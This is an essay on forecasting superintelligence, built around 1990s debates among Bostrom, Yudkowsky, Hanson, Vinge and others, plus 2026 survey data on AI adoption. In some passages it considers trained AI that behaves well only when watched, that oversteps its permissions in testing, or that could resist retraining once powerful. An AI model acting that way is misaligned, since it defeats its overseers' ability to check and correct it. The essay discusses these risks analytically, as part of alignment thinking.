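Hanson could say a good deal about what uploads would want because each one starts as a copy of a particular person. A mind that engineers build from scratch isn't copied from anyone, so a forecaster needs another way to predict what it will want. In his 1998 commentary, Bostrom proposed looking at the values of the people who will create the first posthumans or become them.

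### The track hypothesis

Bostrom called his idea the "track hypothesis". The argument goes as follows:

- people create the superintelligence;
- they are therefore in a position to influence its values;
- it keeps its most fundamental values, however much else about itself it changes;
- its technology gives it the power to make the world fit those values;
- so the world will probably settle into one of a few end states, each of which fulfils some value as completely as possible.

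He called each end state an "attractor", a mathematical term for a state that a system approaches from many starting points. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and someone who knows the shape of the bowl can predict this without tracing the marble's path. A track is a course of development that leads to an attractor.

A forecaster identifies the attractors by listing the values that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Bostrom expected matter in the region the superintelligence colonised to then turn, gradually or very quickly, into structures that contain as much of the chosen value as possible.

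Bostrom had sent an earlier version to the Extropians list in February 1997. *Attractors and Values* (1997) illustrated it with a story he called "somewhat ludicrous". Every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, with roughly equal probability. Its followers are so zealous and well organised that they take over the Earth, using drugs and electrodes to win converts. They then convert the cosmos into whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges that rotate trillions of inscriptions in praise of their god. A forecaster who knew all this could not say which religion would win, or when, but would still know a great deal about the distant future, because the universe would fill up with one of two kinds of object.

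Outside the story, a forecaster needs some reason to expect few attractors. Bostrom's reason was that technology will let people change their desires as well as the world. Many people already have desires about their desires, like a smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes. If a drug could remove the craving, her "higher-order" desire would determine what she wanted from then on. Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) concludes that long-term prediction might depend most on the limits set by physics and on the higher-order desires of whoever has the most power when people become able to choose what they want.

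Bostrom thought many ordinary values would then disappear. People presumably play golf because it is fun, and he saw no reason to suppose they would insist on golf if they could have much more fun, with no ill effects, by stimulating the brain's reward centres. He offered six basic candidates "out of the hat": the most pleasure, the average of what present humans want to want, the deepest or purest conscious experience, the most reproduction, the most practical power and safety, and annihilation. He added that annihilation might also happen without anyone wanting it. He did not commit to any of the six and said a full argument would probably take a book.

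The golf example is weaker than he makes it sound, because some golfers want to play well and would not accept the feeling of having played well as a substitute. If many influential people have values of that kind, there could be many more than six attractors, and a forecast with thousands of possible end states would not be much use.

### What a value does not reveal

Bostrom pointed out that even someone who knew which value would win might know little about the result. He asked what a universe with the most possible pleasure would look like. Answering that would require a theory of which physical structures feel pleasure and how much they feel per unit of matter.

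The answer also depends on how the value adds up. Suppose the makers care about two goods and the superintelligence devotes a share x of all matter to the first and 1 − x to the second. If the total value is

3x + 2(1 − x)

then the best choice is x = 1, and the second good disappears from the universe. If each good matters less the more of it there already is, so that the total is

3√x + 2√(1 − x)

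then the best choice is x = 9/13, and the second good gets about 31 per cent of everything. The makers give the two goods the same weights in both cases, and few people could say which formula comes closer to what they want.

The makers' beliefs also affect the prediction. In his essay, Bostrom considered what would happen if people came to agree on whether a person survives being uploaded by a scan that destroys the brain. Makers who want everyone to live might upload the whole population if they think people survive the procedure, and forbid it if they think it kills them.

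Bostrom also thought that people might be able to describe the future accurately in the abstract and still be unable to imagine living in it. For example, nobody knows what the "hyper-blissful" experiences of a pleasure-maximised universe would feel like. He allowed that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people in this sense as people are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop people from predicting much of what posthumans do.

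### Whether the values would last

In 1998, Yudkowsky objected most firmly to the premise that a superintelligence keeps its basic values. Bostrom thought it a mistake to expect that a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and choose some worthier purpose. He doubted that even humans tend to do this, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one.

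A mind uses its current goals to decide whether to change them. If the bench-builder considered becoming a music lover, it would foresee fewer benches and decline. Similarly, Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people.

But Gandhi can refuse only if he knows what the pill does. A mind that rewrites itself has to predict the effect of every change, and it may make a great many. If it makes a million changes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goals, the probability that at least one does so is

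1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

So a mind can want to keep its values and still lose them by accident.

Yudkowsky raised a related problem in his own commentary. A machine told to "serve humans" might keep those words while "humans" came to include robots, or "serve" came to mean exterminate. Bostrom's reply to the idea of a revolt does not cover this case, because the machine never decides to change its purpose. Yudkowsky preferred to give a machine only goals it could support by reasoning, so that if the reasoning failed, the machine would have no goal left and would stop.

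### Who gets to choose

The premise about power also requires that nobody as strong as the superintelligence is trying to make the world fit different values. In September 1998, replying to Yudkowsky's list of Zone Barriers, Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a power that faces no external competition. That November, Bostrom (1998) explained that a singleton need not be a single mind and could contain many independent ones, including human minds. It mattered more that a singleton did not waste resources globally, as Hanson's competing colonists would. He added that the hypothesis did not specify what the singleton would be efficient *for*, so a forecaster would still have to get that from another source, such as the makers' values.

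Without a singleton, competition may determine which values prevail. In his list of six values, Bostrom cited Hanson's essay on uploads beside "maximal reproduction" and asked whether that value might win on Darwinian grounds if several value systems competed. In Hanson's example, a lawyer who agrees to be copied many times and work for low pay soon outnumbers one who refuses, regardless of what the engineers who scanned them wanted.

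It is also unclear whose values count as the makers'. Bostrom mentions both the people who create the superintelligence and "the most influential people" of the time, and the two groups may want different things. For example, a laboratory's engineers may want to cure diseases, while its investors want a profit and the government wants a weapon.

Vinge imagined two states with military programmes to build a superhuman mind, each believing that whoever finishes first will win for good. The arms race speeds up until, in its final hours, both sides take "very big chances". The leaders presumably want their own people to survive, but a programme in such a hurry might give the mind little more than a wish to defeat the enemy, and it would have no time to check even that.

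### Knowing the result without the moves

Bostrom's forecast covers where the world ends up, but not how it gets there. Yudkowsky later named the general form of this reasoning "Vingean uncertainty". The article of that name uses the term for cases where an observer becomes less able to predict a very intelligent agent's exact actions but more confident about their final outcome. It begins with the passage from Vinge's story collection about the world passing "beyond our understanding", the words that had first won Yudkowsky over. But the article rejects the claim that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own.

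Its main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move. They still knew that it would try to win, because they had built it to search for winning positions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that people become surer of how the game will end even as they become less sure of the next move.

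Chess players have a formula for this kind of confidence. Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised a system that gives each player a rating based on past results. A player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If D is 0, E is 0.5. If D is 400, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and if D is 800, E is about 0.99. So a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91 points in 100 games. This could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Nobody needs to know a single move to work this out, and the weaker player can do the arithmetic as well as the stronger one.

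A spectator can know little about Deep Blue's individual moves and still know a lot about the result. The article explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. In each position, the spectator estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations of both machines on any single turn, but he should expect very different results.

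Suppose that in every position the spectator assigns a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that would in fact lose the game. RandomBlue's chance of getting through a forty-move game without making one is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Deep Blue will hardly ever make one, because it chooses its moves for their results, and the 5 per cent comes from the spectator's ignorance. When a surprising move looks bad, the spectator should therefore conclude that he has probably missed something if Deep Blue made it, but that it is probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

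This inference requires knowing the player's goal. If a gambler has paid a strong player to lose, the player still has a 400-point rating advantage, but the formula gives the wrong forecast, and extra skill only makes the deliberate loss more believable.

Predicting from the makers' values also requires knowing how competent the agent is at the task. Elo ratings measure competence at chess, and Deep Blue's programmers also knew how it worked, but neither would help anyone predict how well Deep Blue would run a shop. Nobody has a record of posthumans reshaping a planet, so forecasters have to infer their competence from general arguments about intelligence.

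Even with both pieces of information, the forecast can fail in very simple, closed domains, according to the article. In noughts and crosses, for example, an ordinary adult can learn perfect play, so a superhuman opponent will only draw, and its moves may be easy to predict. A more serious problem is that posthumans may oppose one another. If two equally strong players both want to win, each has an expected score of one half. Bostrom's prediction about end states therefore needs something like a singleton, or at least posthumans with compatible goals.

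The forecast also covers only the outcomes that the goal specifies. A spectator who is sure that Deep Blue will win can't tell whether its bishops will survive, because Deep Blue will sacrifice them if that helps. Similarly, someone who knew that a superintelligence's goal was to have as much computing power as possible could predict large computers, but not what would happen to people, unless he also knew whether they were in the way.

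People can sometimes recognise competence without knowing the goal. The article gives the example of a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. Without knowing what the machine was for, an engineer could tell that the pipes were hard so that they would keep their shape and that the cables carried power efficiently. He could reasonably conclude that its designers were very intelligent, but he still wouldn't know whether it was safe to stand near.

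Posthumans who design their own successors would face the same uncertainty. If the successor is more intelligent, its designer cannot check its future actions one by one and has to rely on general knowledge of what it wants and how well it reasons. The problem of giving a greater mind the right values would therefore come up again with each generation, though the designers would be much better equipped than people to solve it.

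### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky still thought that nobody should try to choose a superintelligence's values, because it would discover the good by itself. Bostrom replied on the list on 4 December, disputing Yudkowsky's premise that nobody knows what is objectively moral. He thought everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He argued that if people already know some moral truths, they may have duties that affect how they bring about the Singularity, including a duty to ensure that people now alive can survive it.

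Yudkowsky answered three hours later. He thought it at least 90 per cent likely that such torture is not right, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. But he asked why people should not leave the moral obligations to the superintelligences. If human survival really was a moral requirement, he argued, the superintelligences would see that and act on it. If morality turned out not to bind them, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it".

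That is a strange place to stop, since by his own account the experiment might kill everyone. He didn't want to wait because he thought that the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to destroy itself first. That risk alone doesn't justify haste, because people could also use the time to work on the problem he had just described.

On 7 December, Bostrom (1998) proposed that people define a moral system that placed great value on their own survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He expected a superintelligence to be able to work out what people meant by words such as "good" and "right", so its makers would not need to define every term. But he thought that understanding the word "good" would not by itself make it want to do good.

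Yudkowsky had objected that a rigid rule could be worse than none. With a bad definition of "human", a machine might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom suggested a clause that let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the other rules. This would help if people noticed a mistake in time and the machine was still disposed to follow the clause. It would also require rules about who can vote, since an upload could gain a million votes by copying itself just before an election.

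Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom replied that people should climb aboard early, before it picked up speed, and try to get into the driver's seat. Bostrom answered "Then possibly we're fucked" when Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got the values wrong.

Over the next few years, Yudkowsky came to believe that someone had to choose the values. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he describes the mistake made by his younger self, whom he calls "Eliezer1997". Eliezer1997 had argued that one could always assume life has meaning, and so ignore cases in which superintelligences were not drawn to anything in particular. Yudkowsky traced the flaw to treating "right" as if it meant "universally compelling", so that whatever was right would have to move every mind that understood it. A machine whose only goal is to make park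 benches could follow every step of an argument that suffering is bad, agree that people use the word "bad" correctly, and go back to making benches.

Yudkowsky changed his view gradually. He dates the creation of the Singularity Institute, the organisation he worked through, to July 2000. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he began working full time that year on how to put a morality into an AI, after years of justifying not doing so. Even in 2001 he described this work as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. He later thought this face-saving description had helped him, because he could admit a 10 per cent chance of having been wrong, then a 20 per cent chance, without giving up his old view all at once.

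In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical document, Yudkowsky set out the design features and architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need, and analysed how its psychology was likely to differ from a human one. Three years earlier, he had told people never to try to control an AI except with truthful logic.

Bostrom's later paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* keeps part of what Yudkowsky had believed. It says that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would still have to specify its original motivations. By then both men thought that values do not simply come with intelligence. That view supports Bostrom's premise that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but not his premise that its makers can give it the goal they want.

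### Whether makers can set the values

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He seems to have had in mind goals that engineers write down, as programmers write instructions. In the same symposium, Vinge expected engineers to turn instead to "non-deterministic, biological approaches" for large systems if the Singularity was on its way. He thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Asked whether anyone would trust such a system with human lives, he said yes, if it was large and complex enough, and cited the fictional dog Lassie.

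He was closer to the truth about method. Companies train today's leading AI systems by adjusting a very large network until its behaviour scores well, and nobody writes the resulting goals into it line by line. Like dog owners, they may not be able to tell from behaviour what their training has taught. A dog that no longer takes food from the table may have learned not to steal, or only not to steal while its owner is in the room, and the owner sees the same behaviour at dinner either way.

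The same difficulty can arise with a much simpler goal than a complete morality. Suppose a company trains a model to do only what it has permission to do, then finds in testing that it sometimes oversteps. The company would have wanted the right thing and still not got it. But the test alone would not prove that the model had the wrong values, because it might have misunderstood its limits.

In this example, the company can withhold the model and retrain it, but only because the model is not powerful enough to stop it. Nobody can count on that being true of a superintelligence.

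If makers can set an AI's values only roughly, a forecaster who uses Bostrom's method has to study how AIs are trained as well as what their makers value, and has to consider more possible end states. In 1998 Bostrom could leave out a universe of park benches because nobody would choose one, but training can accidentally produce a goal that nobody chose.

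## Gradual change, with people changing alongside it

Bostrom's method predicts where the world might end up, but most people making plans want to know about the next ten or twenty years. Several of the 1998 commentators expected that they could follow events during that time. Some thought the rest of the world would slow down even a very fast mind, which would give people time to revise their forecasts. Others thought people would improve along with the technology and so continue to see some way ahead.

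On 7 September Hanson wrote that the main disagreement was now about timing. He said most thoughtful people would accept that the world might be very hard to imagine after our descendants had improved their technology for another billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI. He questioned whether it would quickly make itself much more intelligent, and he doubted even more that a superhuman mind would transform the world within days or weeks. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", he wrote, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

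His main reason was that thinking is only part of most work. A fast mind still has to run experiments and wait for the results. It also needs money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their usual pace. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six years of trials in patients. A mind that thinks s times faster needs

6 + 4/s

years. If s is 10, the drug takes 6.4 years, and if s is a million, it takes just over six. Everything beyond the first tenfold increase in speed saves less than five months.

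This calculation assumes that the trials always take six years. A fast mind could replace some of them with simulations, as Vinge expected, where it had an accurate model of the body. It could also develop a hundred drugs at once, so patients would receive a hundred new treatments after the six-year wait. More's argument therefore supports the claim that the first results would be slow to arrive better than the claim that they would be small.

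Max More thought one superintelligence, or even a few, would hardly speed up the economy, but that millions of fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". However, a few minds running on computers could copy themselves into millions, as Hanson's uploads do.

As a precedent, More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve, and that the improvement came only as they redesigned their procedures. A company gains little from giving every clerk a computer if each form still needs five managers' signatures. The precedent is weaker for a machine that can replace the managers too, or for a new company that never hires them. More himself allowed that physical changes might not be slow if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence.

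Benford compressed a similar objection into mathematics, writing that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and power failures would interrupt any group that tried to pull away from the rest of humanity. In the growth model with φ equal to 2, such a term might give

X′ = gX² − rX³

where r measures the resistance. X now levels off at g/r and never becomes infinite.

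However, the resistance has to grow faster than the growth it opposes. A weaker term, −rX, would not stop X from going to infinity if X started above r/g. Even the stronger term may leave a very high limit. If X starts at 1, g is 1 and r is one-millionth, X can grow almost a millionfold. Vinge had never claimed that anything would become infinite, so removing the infinity does not by itself answer his argument.

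Benford also thought that people who went through the Singularity would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge disagreed with him only on this point, finding it plausible that posthumans "would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not need those who stayed behind.

"Soon" could be a long time, because a factory that makes advanced chips buys mirrors, chemicals and electricity from other firms, which have suppliers of their own. Posthumans who wanted to make their own computers would have to reproduce a good part of the world economy or find a much simpler way to make them. Until then they would have to trade with people, persuade them or rob them, and the delays that More describes would still affect them. Once they were self-sufficient, most of those delays would disappear. A forecaster who accepts both arguments should expect a period of fairly gradual change,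 but needs some idea of how long posthumans would take to reach that point.

### How far one group could get ahead

In his commentary, Sandberg asked whether a small group could leave everyone else behind. Differences grow if technology builds on itself faster than it spreads, but trade, scientific publication and ordinary learning help it spread. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had a mobile phone, and owning one was no longer a sign of status.

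Sandberg thought technologies were spreading faster over time, but that one had to compare this with the speed at which new ones appeared. If the leaders' technology doubles in power every D years and everyone else copies it L years later, the leaders are ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If technology doubles in capability every twenty years and takes five years to spread, the leaders are about 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month and takes two years to spread, they are ahead by a factor of nearly 17 million. So the gap can get much wider even when technology spreads faster than it used to.

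Sandberg gave a reason to doubt that a small group could keep up such a pace on its own. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a project needs experts from more fields. He guessed that the smallest group of humans able to develop technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. A posthuman that could learn many specialisms, or copy itself and train each copy in a different one, might need far fewer collaborators.

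He also considered "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He thought such a technology would have to meet four conditions:

- no other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration;
- the owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival;
- the owner can detect attempts to do so;
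- the owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons did not meet those conditions. The United States had the bomb first but could not stop other countries from building their own. Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to emerge from years of research by competing groups, with plenty of early prototypes, so he doubted that either would become dominant. If he was right, it would be hard to create Bostrom's singleton by winning a race. But unlike a bomb, a superhuman mind might help its owner design a better one and find hidden laboratories.

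In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge questioned whether old equipment would delay the adoption of new equipment. In the past, advanced regions had been reluctant to scrap equipment they had paid for, so latecomers could sometimes catch up by installing the newest version first. Vinge expected an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, so superior and easy to install that people would have to adopt it despite huge investments in the old kind. He added that the owners of the old infrastructure might see this as an enormous disaster.

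Vinge also suggested signs that the Singularity was developing. The most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. There would also be "true, persistent technological unemployment", rather than jobs moving between parts of the economy.

### How companies have adopted AI

Finney thought ideas might come out of laboratories much faster than society could adopt them. Some people would push ahead, some would hang back and others would try to hold society together, a strain he called "social shear". In another of the messages from Finney and colleagues, Hanson answered that economic growth had long worked like this. There had always been more ideas than people could implement, he said, and how fast people could absorb change had long been a limit.

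Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, that 80 per cent of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. Only 37 per cent of respondents credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, spread unevenly. The share of organisations using them beyond the trial stage rose from 27 to 40 per cent among those with revenues above a billion dollars, but stayed at 22 per cent among smaller ones.

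According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Of the respondents, 12 per cent reported this wider use of agents in IT, but only 3 per cent reported it in manufacturing. That fits More's view that physical changes take longer, though some of the gap must come from organisations that don't manufacture anything.

In the same survey, 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 per cent said that it had, but 39 per cent expected it to do so in the next year. These answers don't show whether Vinge's second sign has appeared, because someone who loses a job at one company may find work at another.

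More's explanation of the delay with computers also fits the most successful users of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 6 per cent of respondents who attributed at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit to AI and said it had brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others. The group has only 92 people, and well-run companies may be better both at redesigning work and at making money.

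McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that companies need more than the tools. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the report's contributors, writes that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". Hanson wrote almost the same thing in 1998, but Balakrishnan's remark is commentary, and the survey did not measure it. The figures come from people's accounts of their own work and employers, some of which may be mistaken.

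Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. This result supports Vinge, because software that a company can replace this easily is close to the throw-away infrastructure he expected.

On the whole, the survey supports More's prediction for a period in which people still run the companies, and forecasters can use it for that period. It can't show how quickly posthumans would change an economy they ran. It also measures how widely companies use AI, but a laboratory could make a great advance while most companies were still learning to use last year's system.

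### Curves that are about to bend

Most growth probably does follow the S-shaped curve that McCluskey wanted people to expect, but a forecaster also has to know where its midpoint is. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data seldom reveal it. Their standard example is logistic growth, which they write as

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. If y is 1, a ceiling of a thousand makes that term 0.999 and a ceiling of a million makes it 0.999999. An error of one per cent in the measurements would hide the difference. On some other S-shaped curves, growth is exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling, so even perfect early data would contain no information about where it ends.

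Forecasters who fit these curves also tend to put the midpoint too close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has continued to rise. A paper published in July 2020 forecast 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues recommend using as much knowledge as possible about what drives the growth and what will limit it.

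McCluskey's curve is a good reason not to expect infinite growth, but it doesn't show whether superhuman intelligence will arrive before progress slows. One S-shaped curve may also follow another. Broderick (2012) later imagined technological change as a series of them, each steeper than the last and taking over as the previous one flattened. He thought this would leave people with no pattern on which to base their expectations.

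Chislenko worried instead that people choose the wrong curves. They had once extrapolated world population growth, then energy use, then expansion into space. Population growth and energy use slowed, and people turned to computer speed and memory before expansion into space had time to slow too. He thought it natural to pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. An S-shaped curve would also lead one to expect this, because growth is fastest at the midpoint, just before it starts to slow.

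Chislenko recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A child one metre tall at five would be four metres tall at fifteen. Everyone knows why this won't happen, and Chislenko wanted forecasters to have the same kind of knowledge about technology before extending a trend.

Vinge agreed about the pattern, but thought that computer hardware deserved special attention because it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence more directly than a larger population or more energy does. Chislenko anticipated this argument in his commentary. He wrote that if engineers can model a small insect now and have machines a million times more powerful in forty years, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects", unless someone also finds better designs.

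### A horizon that moves with the observer

Chislenko proposed replacing "Singularity" with "Concept Horizon". A horizon depends on where someone stands, so different people reach it at different times, and it moves as they do. He thought most people had already reached theirs, because they had no useful model of where civilisation was going and further progress would leave them about as confused as before.

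Lorrey concluded, more cheerfully, that the Singularity "is ALWAYS in the future", because people see further ahead as they become more intelligent. He thought that he and other members of the list could already imagine more of the future than "the average broom pusher", and that some people must find the list's internet civilisation superhumanly incomprehensible. Broderick replied sarcastically that this must be why those people used such worshipful terms as "geek" and "nerd".

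Another subscriber, den Otter, thought it more useful to define the Singularity by the emergence of superintelligence, which would happen at a fixed time, perhaps thirty years away. He also objected to Lorrey's comparison, arguing that people with very different amounts of knowledge still belong to one species and share basic human traits, whereas a superintelligence would be like "a completely alien life form".

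Lorrey is right only about people who improve as fast as technology does. Suppose a woman can understand technology up to ten times as advanced as she is, and the most advanced technology starts at her level and doubles every year. She will always be able to understand it if she improves at the same rate, but if she stays as she is, it will be beyond her in a little over three years. None of Vinge's readers in 1993 were improving at that rate, and some of them might never do so.

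Lorrey expected anyone too many "software generations" behind to become obsolete, and he told them not to feel bad, because there would always be "niches and reservations" for them. For people who are not augmented, then, his account amounts to much the same thing as Vinge's.

The idea that people will change gradually along with the world gives only limited help with planning, even to someone who expects to be augmented. A student who will understand calculus next year can't use it in an exam today. Similarly, a person who will understand the world of 2050 when she gets there still has to decide what to study and how to invest using what she knows in 2026.

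Sullivan made a more useful version of the argument in his commentary. He agreed that progress would bewilder anyone who stood still and watched it. But the people who cause the changes, and those who eagerly follow them, constantly revise their ideas, and he found it implausible that even they would lose track. He thought the rest of humanity could keep up too, perhaps with better schools than his own, which he remembered with horror for teaching him addition and ancient Mesopotamia year after year.

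An unaugmented person can follow this advice by making short-term forecasts and correcting them often, but only if there is time to make the corrections. If the transition from human-level to superhuman intelligence takes twenty years, she can revise her forecast every year, but if it takes an afternoon, she may not have time to revise it at all. Sullivan's argument therefore depends on something like More's, which gives a reason to expect the slower transition.

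### Firms as superhuman minds

Sullivan went further in the open discussion, arguing that superhuman intelligence already existed in the form of companies and markets. His message, one of those from Finney and colleagues, compares them with two inventions from science fiction. One is from Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which civilisations in the High Beyond make things that others can understand but can't produce, because the physics there allows more complex organisation. Sullivan wrote that rich countries do the same because literacy, reliable contracts and a working price system let large numbers of strangers cooperate.

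His other comparison was with the Great Link in *Star Trek*, an ocean of shape-changing beings who merge and share their thoughts. In what he called the "Great Market", people form organisations for projects too large for any individual to grasp, then dissolve them and form others. They built a huge war machine in the 1940s, dismantled most of it afterwards, and later formed another large organisation to reach the Moon. The head of a company has an ordinary human mind, but makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of work by other people.

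Sullivan concluded that direct links between brains would change "everything and not very much". They would transform what it is like to be a person, but above the level of the individual they would mostly make existing kinds of cooperation more efficient. He wrote that people might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output. He also did not expect the links to make posthumans perfectly rational, since even the closely connected parts of a single brain produce slips of the tongue.

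Vinge took this kind of possibility seriously and called it the "Metaman" scenario, after Gregory Stock's name for a superorganism made up of people and their machines. He expected it to involve a "very 'gentle' take off". In his list of bets, it tied for third with intelligence amplification. He also recalled that at the 1982 meeting where he first used the word "singularity" for his idea, an audience member said this version had happened centuries ago.

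Firms give forecasters some practice with superhuman systems. An investor who could not design any part of a Boeing 747 can still read Boeing's accounts, compare its orders with its costs and make a reasonable guess about next year's profit. But this is possible partly because people run the firm. Its engineers can explain their own parts of the aircraft, its staff work for wages and need sleep, and a court can order it to hand over its records. A company staffed entirely by posthumans might have none of these features. Sullivan thought, based on the theory of computation, that people could in principle understand such minds too.

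### From embryo to child

Vinge answered the supporters of "horizon" on 19 September. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the Singularity as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggested earlier technological changes, which the human mind had been flexible enough to adapt to. He thought this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human or, he added with a smiley, between a goldfish and a human.

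His other objection was that a horizon implies a traveller who remains the same person on the way. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo developing into a child. That change seemed to him too large to describe as the embryo moving towards a horizon, even though the child could be called an enhanced embryo because it includes everything that was there before. He also imagined the distributed computer systems of the time scaled up until some of their temporary processes were as powerful as a human mind. He found it hard to see this as "'us' just moving along to better things".

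If Vinge is right, Lorrey can't assure people that they will understand the future when they reach it, because they may not be the ones who reach it. The embryo is an extreme example, though, because it has no beliefs or plans that could turn out to be wrong. A six-year-old is closer to the position of Vinge's readers. She can correctly predict that she will be taller and have a job, but she can't predict much about what she will care about at forty. Most people would still say that she and the adult are the same person.

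Chislenko had already written that changing familiar things beyond recognition, even by improving them, looks much like destroying them, and he called this "death forward". His suggestion for living with the problem was to "junk the outdated concept of static identity, and think of yourself as a process". Someone who can do this may find the change less frightening, but it won't help her work out what the process will turn into, which she would need to know to decide whether to begin it.

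## Whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one

Anyone who stays human will have to understand posthumans from the outside, if at all. Vinge's best-known comparison, in Hanson's wording, is that "posthumans are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish".

Hanson listed this as one of two essential claims in Vinge's writings and said he was paraphrasing. The goldfish was Vinge's own example, though it seems to come from an interview. His essay used rabbits, robins and chimpanzees instead (Vinge, 1993). Hanson put "goldfish" and "permanently clueless" in quotation marks, and in the version of his commentary in More and Vita-More's collection, the only reference for that paragraph is Kevin Kelly's 1995 interview with Vinge in *Wired*.

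How much people could understand about posthumans depends on which animal people are compared to. A chimpanzee in a zoo can learn which keeper brings the fruit, when he comes and what behaviour annoys him. If posthumans are to people as people are to chimpanzees, people may know a fair amount about them, though not what they say to each other. A goldfish knows much less about people than a chimpanzee does. Vinge used both animals in a single sentence on 19 September, so he was probably not trying to measure the gap precisely.

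Hanson doubted that creatures can be ranked on a single line from stupid to clever, with each unable to understand those far above it. He thought this view ignored findings from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour that intelligence has many dimensions. A mind could be far ahead of people on some of them and still be fairly easy to understand.

### Abstract thought as a threshold

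Hanson thought a goldfish can't understand people because it seems unable to think abstractly about anything, presumably including other goldfish. He thought our ancestors crossed a threshold when they acquired general language, perhaps because life in a large tribe meant keeping track of who had said what about whom. Other animals have impressive skills, but little ability to abstract from their experience or tell one another about it.

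He found the same sharp line between general systems and much more restricted ones in theories of language, logic and computation. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and making it faster will not let it add two numbers. A general-purpose computer can add, play chess or imitate a turnstile, depending on its program. If goldfish resemble the turnstile and people resemble the computer, then a posthuman is a better computer, and the goldfish is a poor guide to how people would fare.

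On this account, how well one mind can understand another depends on whether it can think abstractly and on how much it knows about minds in general. People can learn more about minds, and Hanson pointed out how much they had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He accepted that the best description of some new kind of mind might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop them or follow someone else's explanation of them.

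This explains the goldfish's limits, but it doesn't show that there is only one threshold. A goldfish can't notice that it lacks abstract thought. If people lacked some further ability, they might not notice either, and a posthuman couldn't make them understand a concept that depended on it. Vinge can't easily say what that ability would be, since he is human too, but he would have this difficulty whether or not the ability exists.

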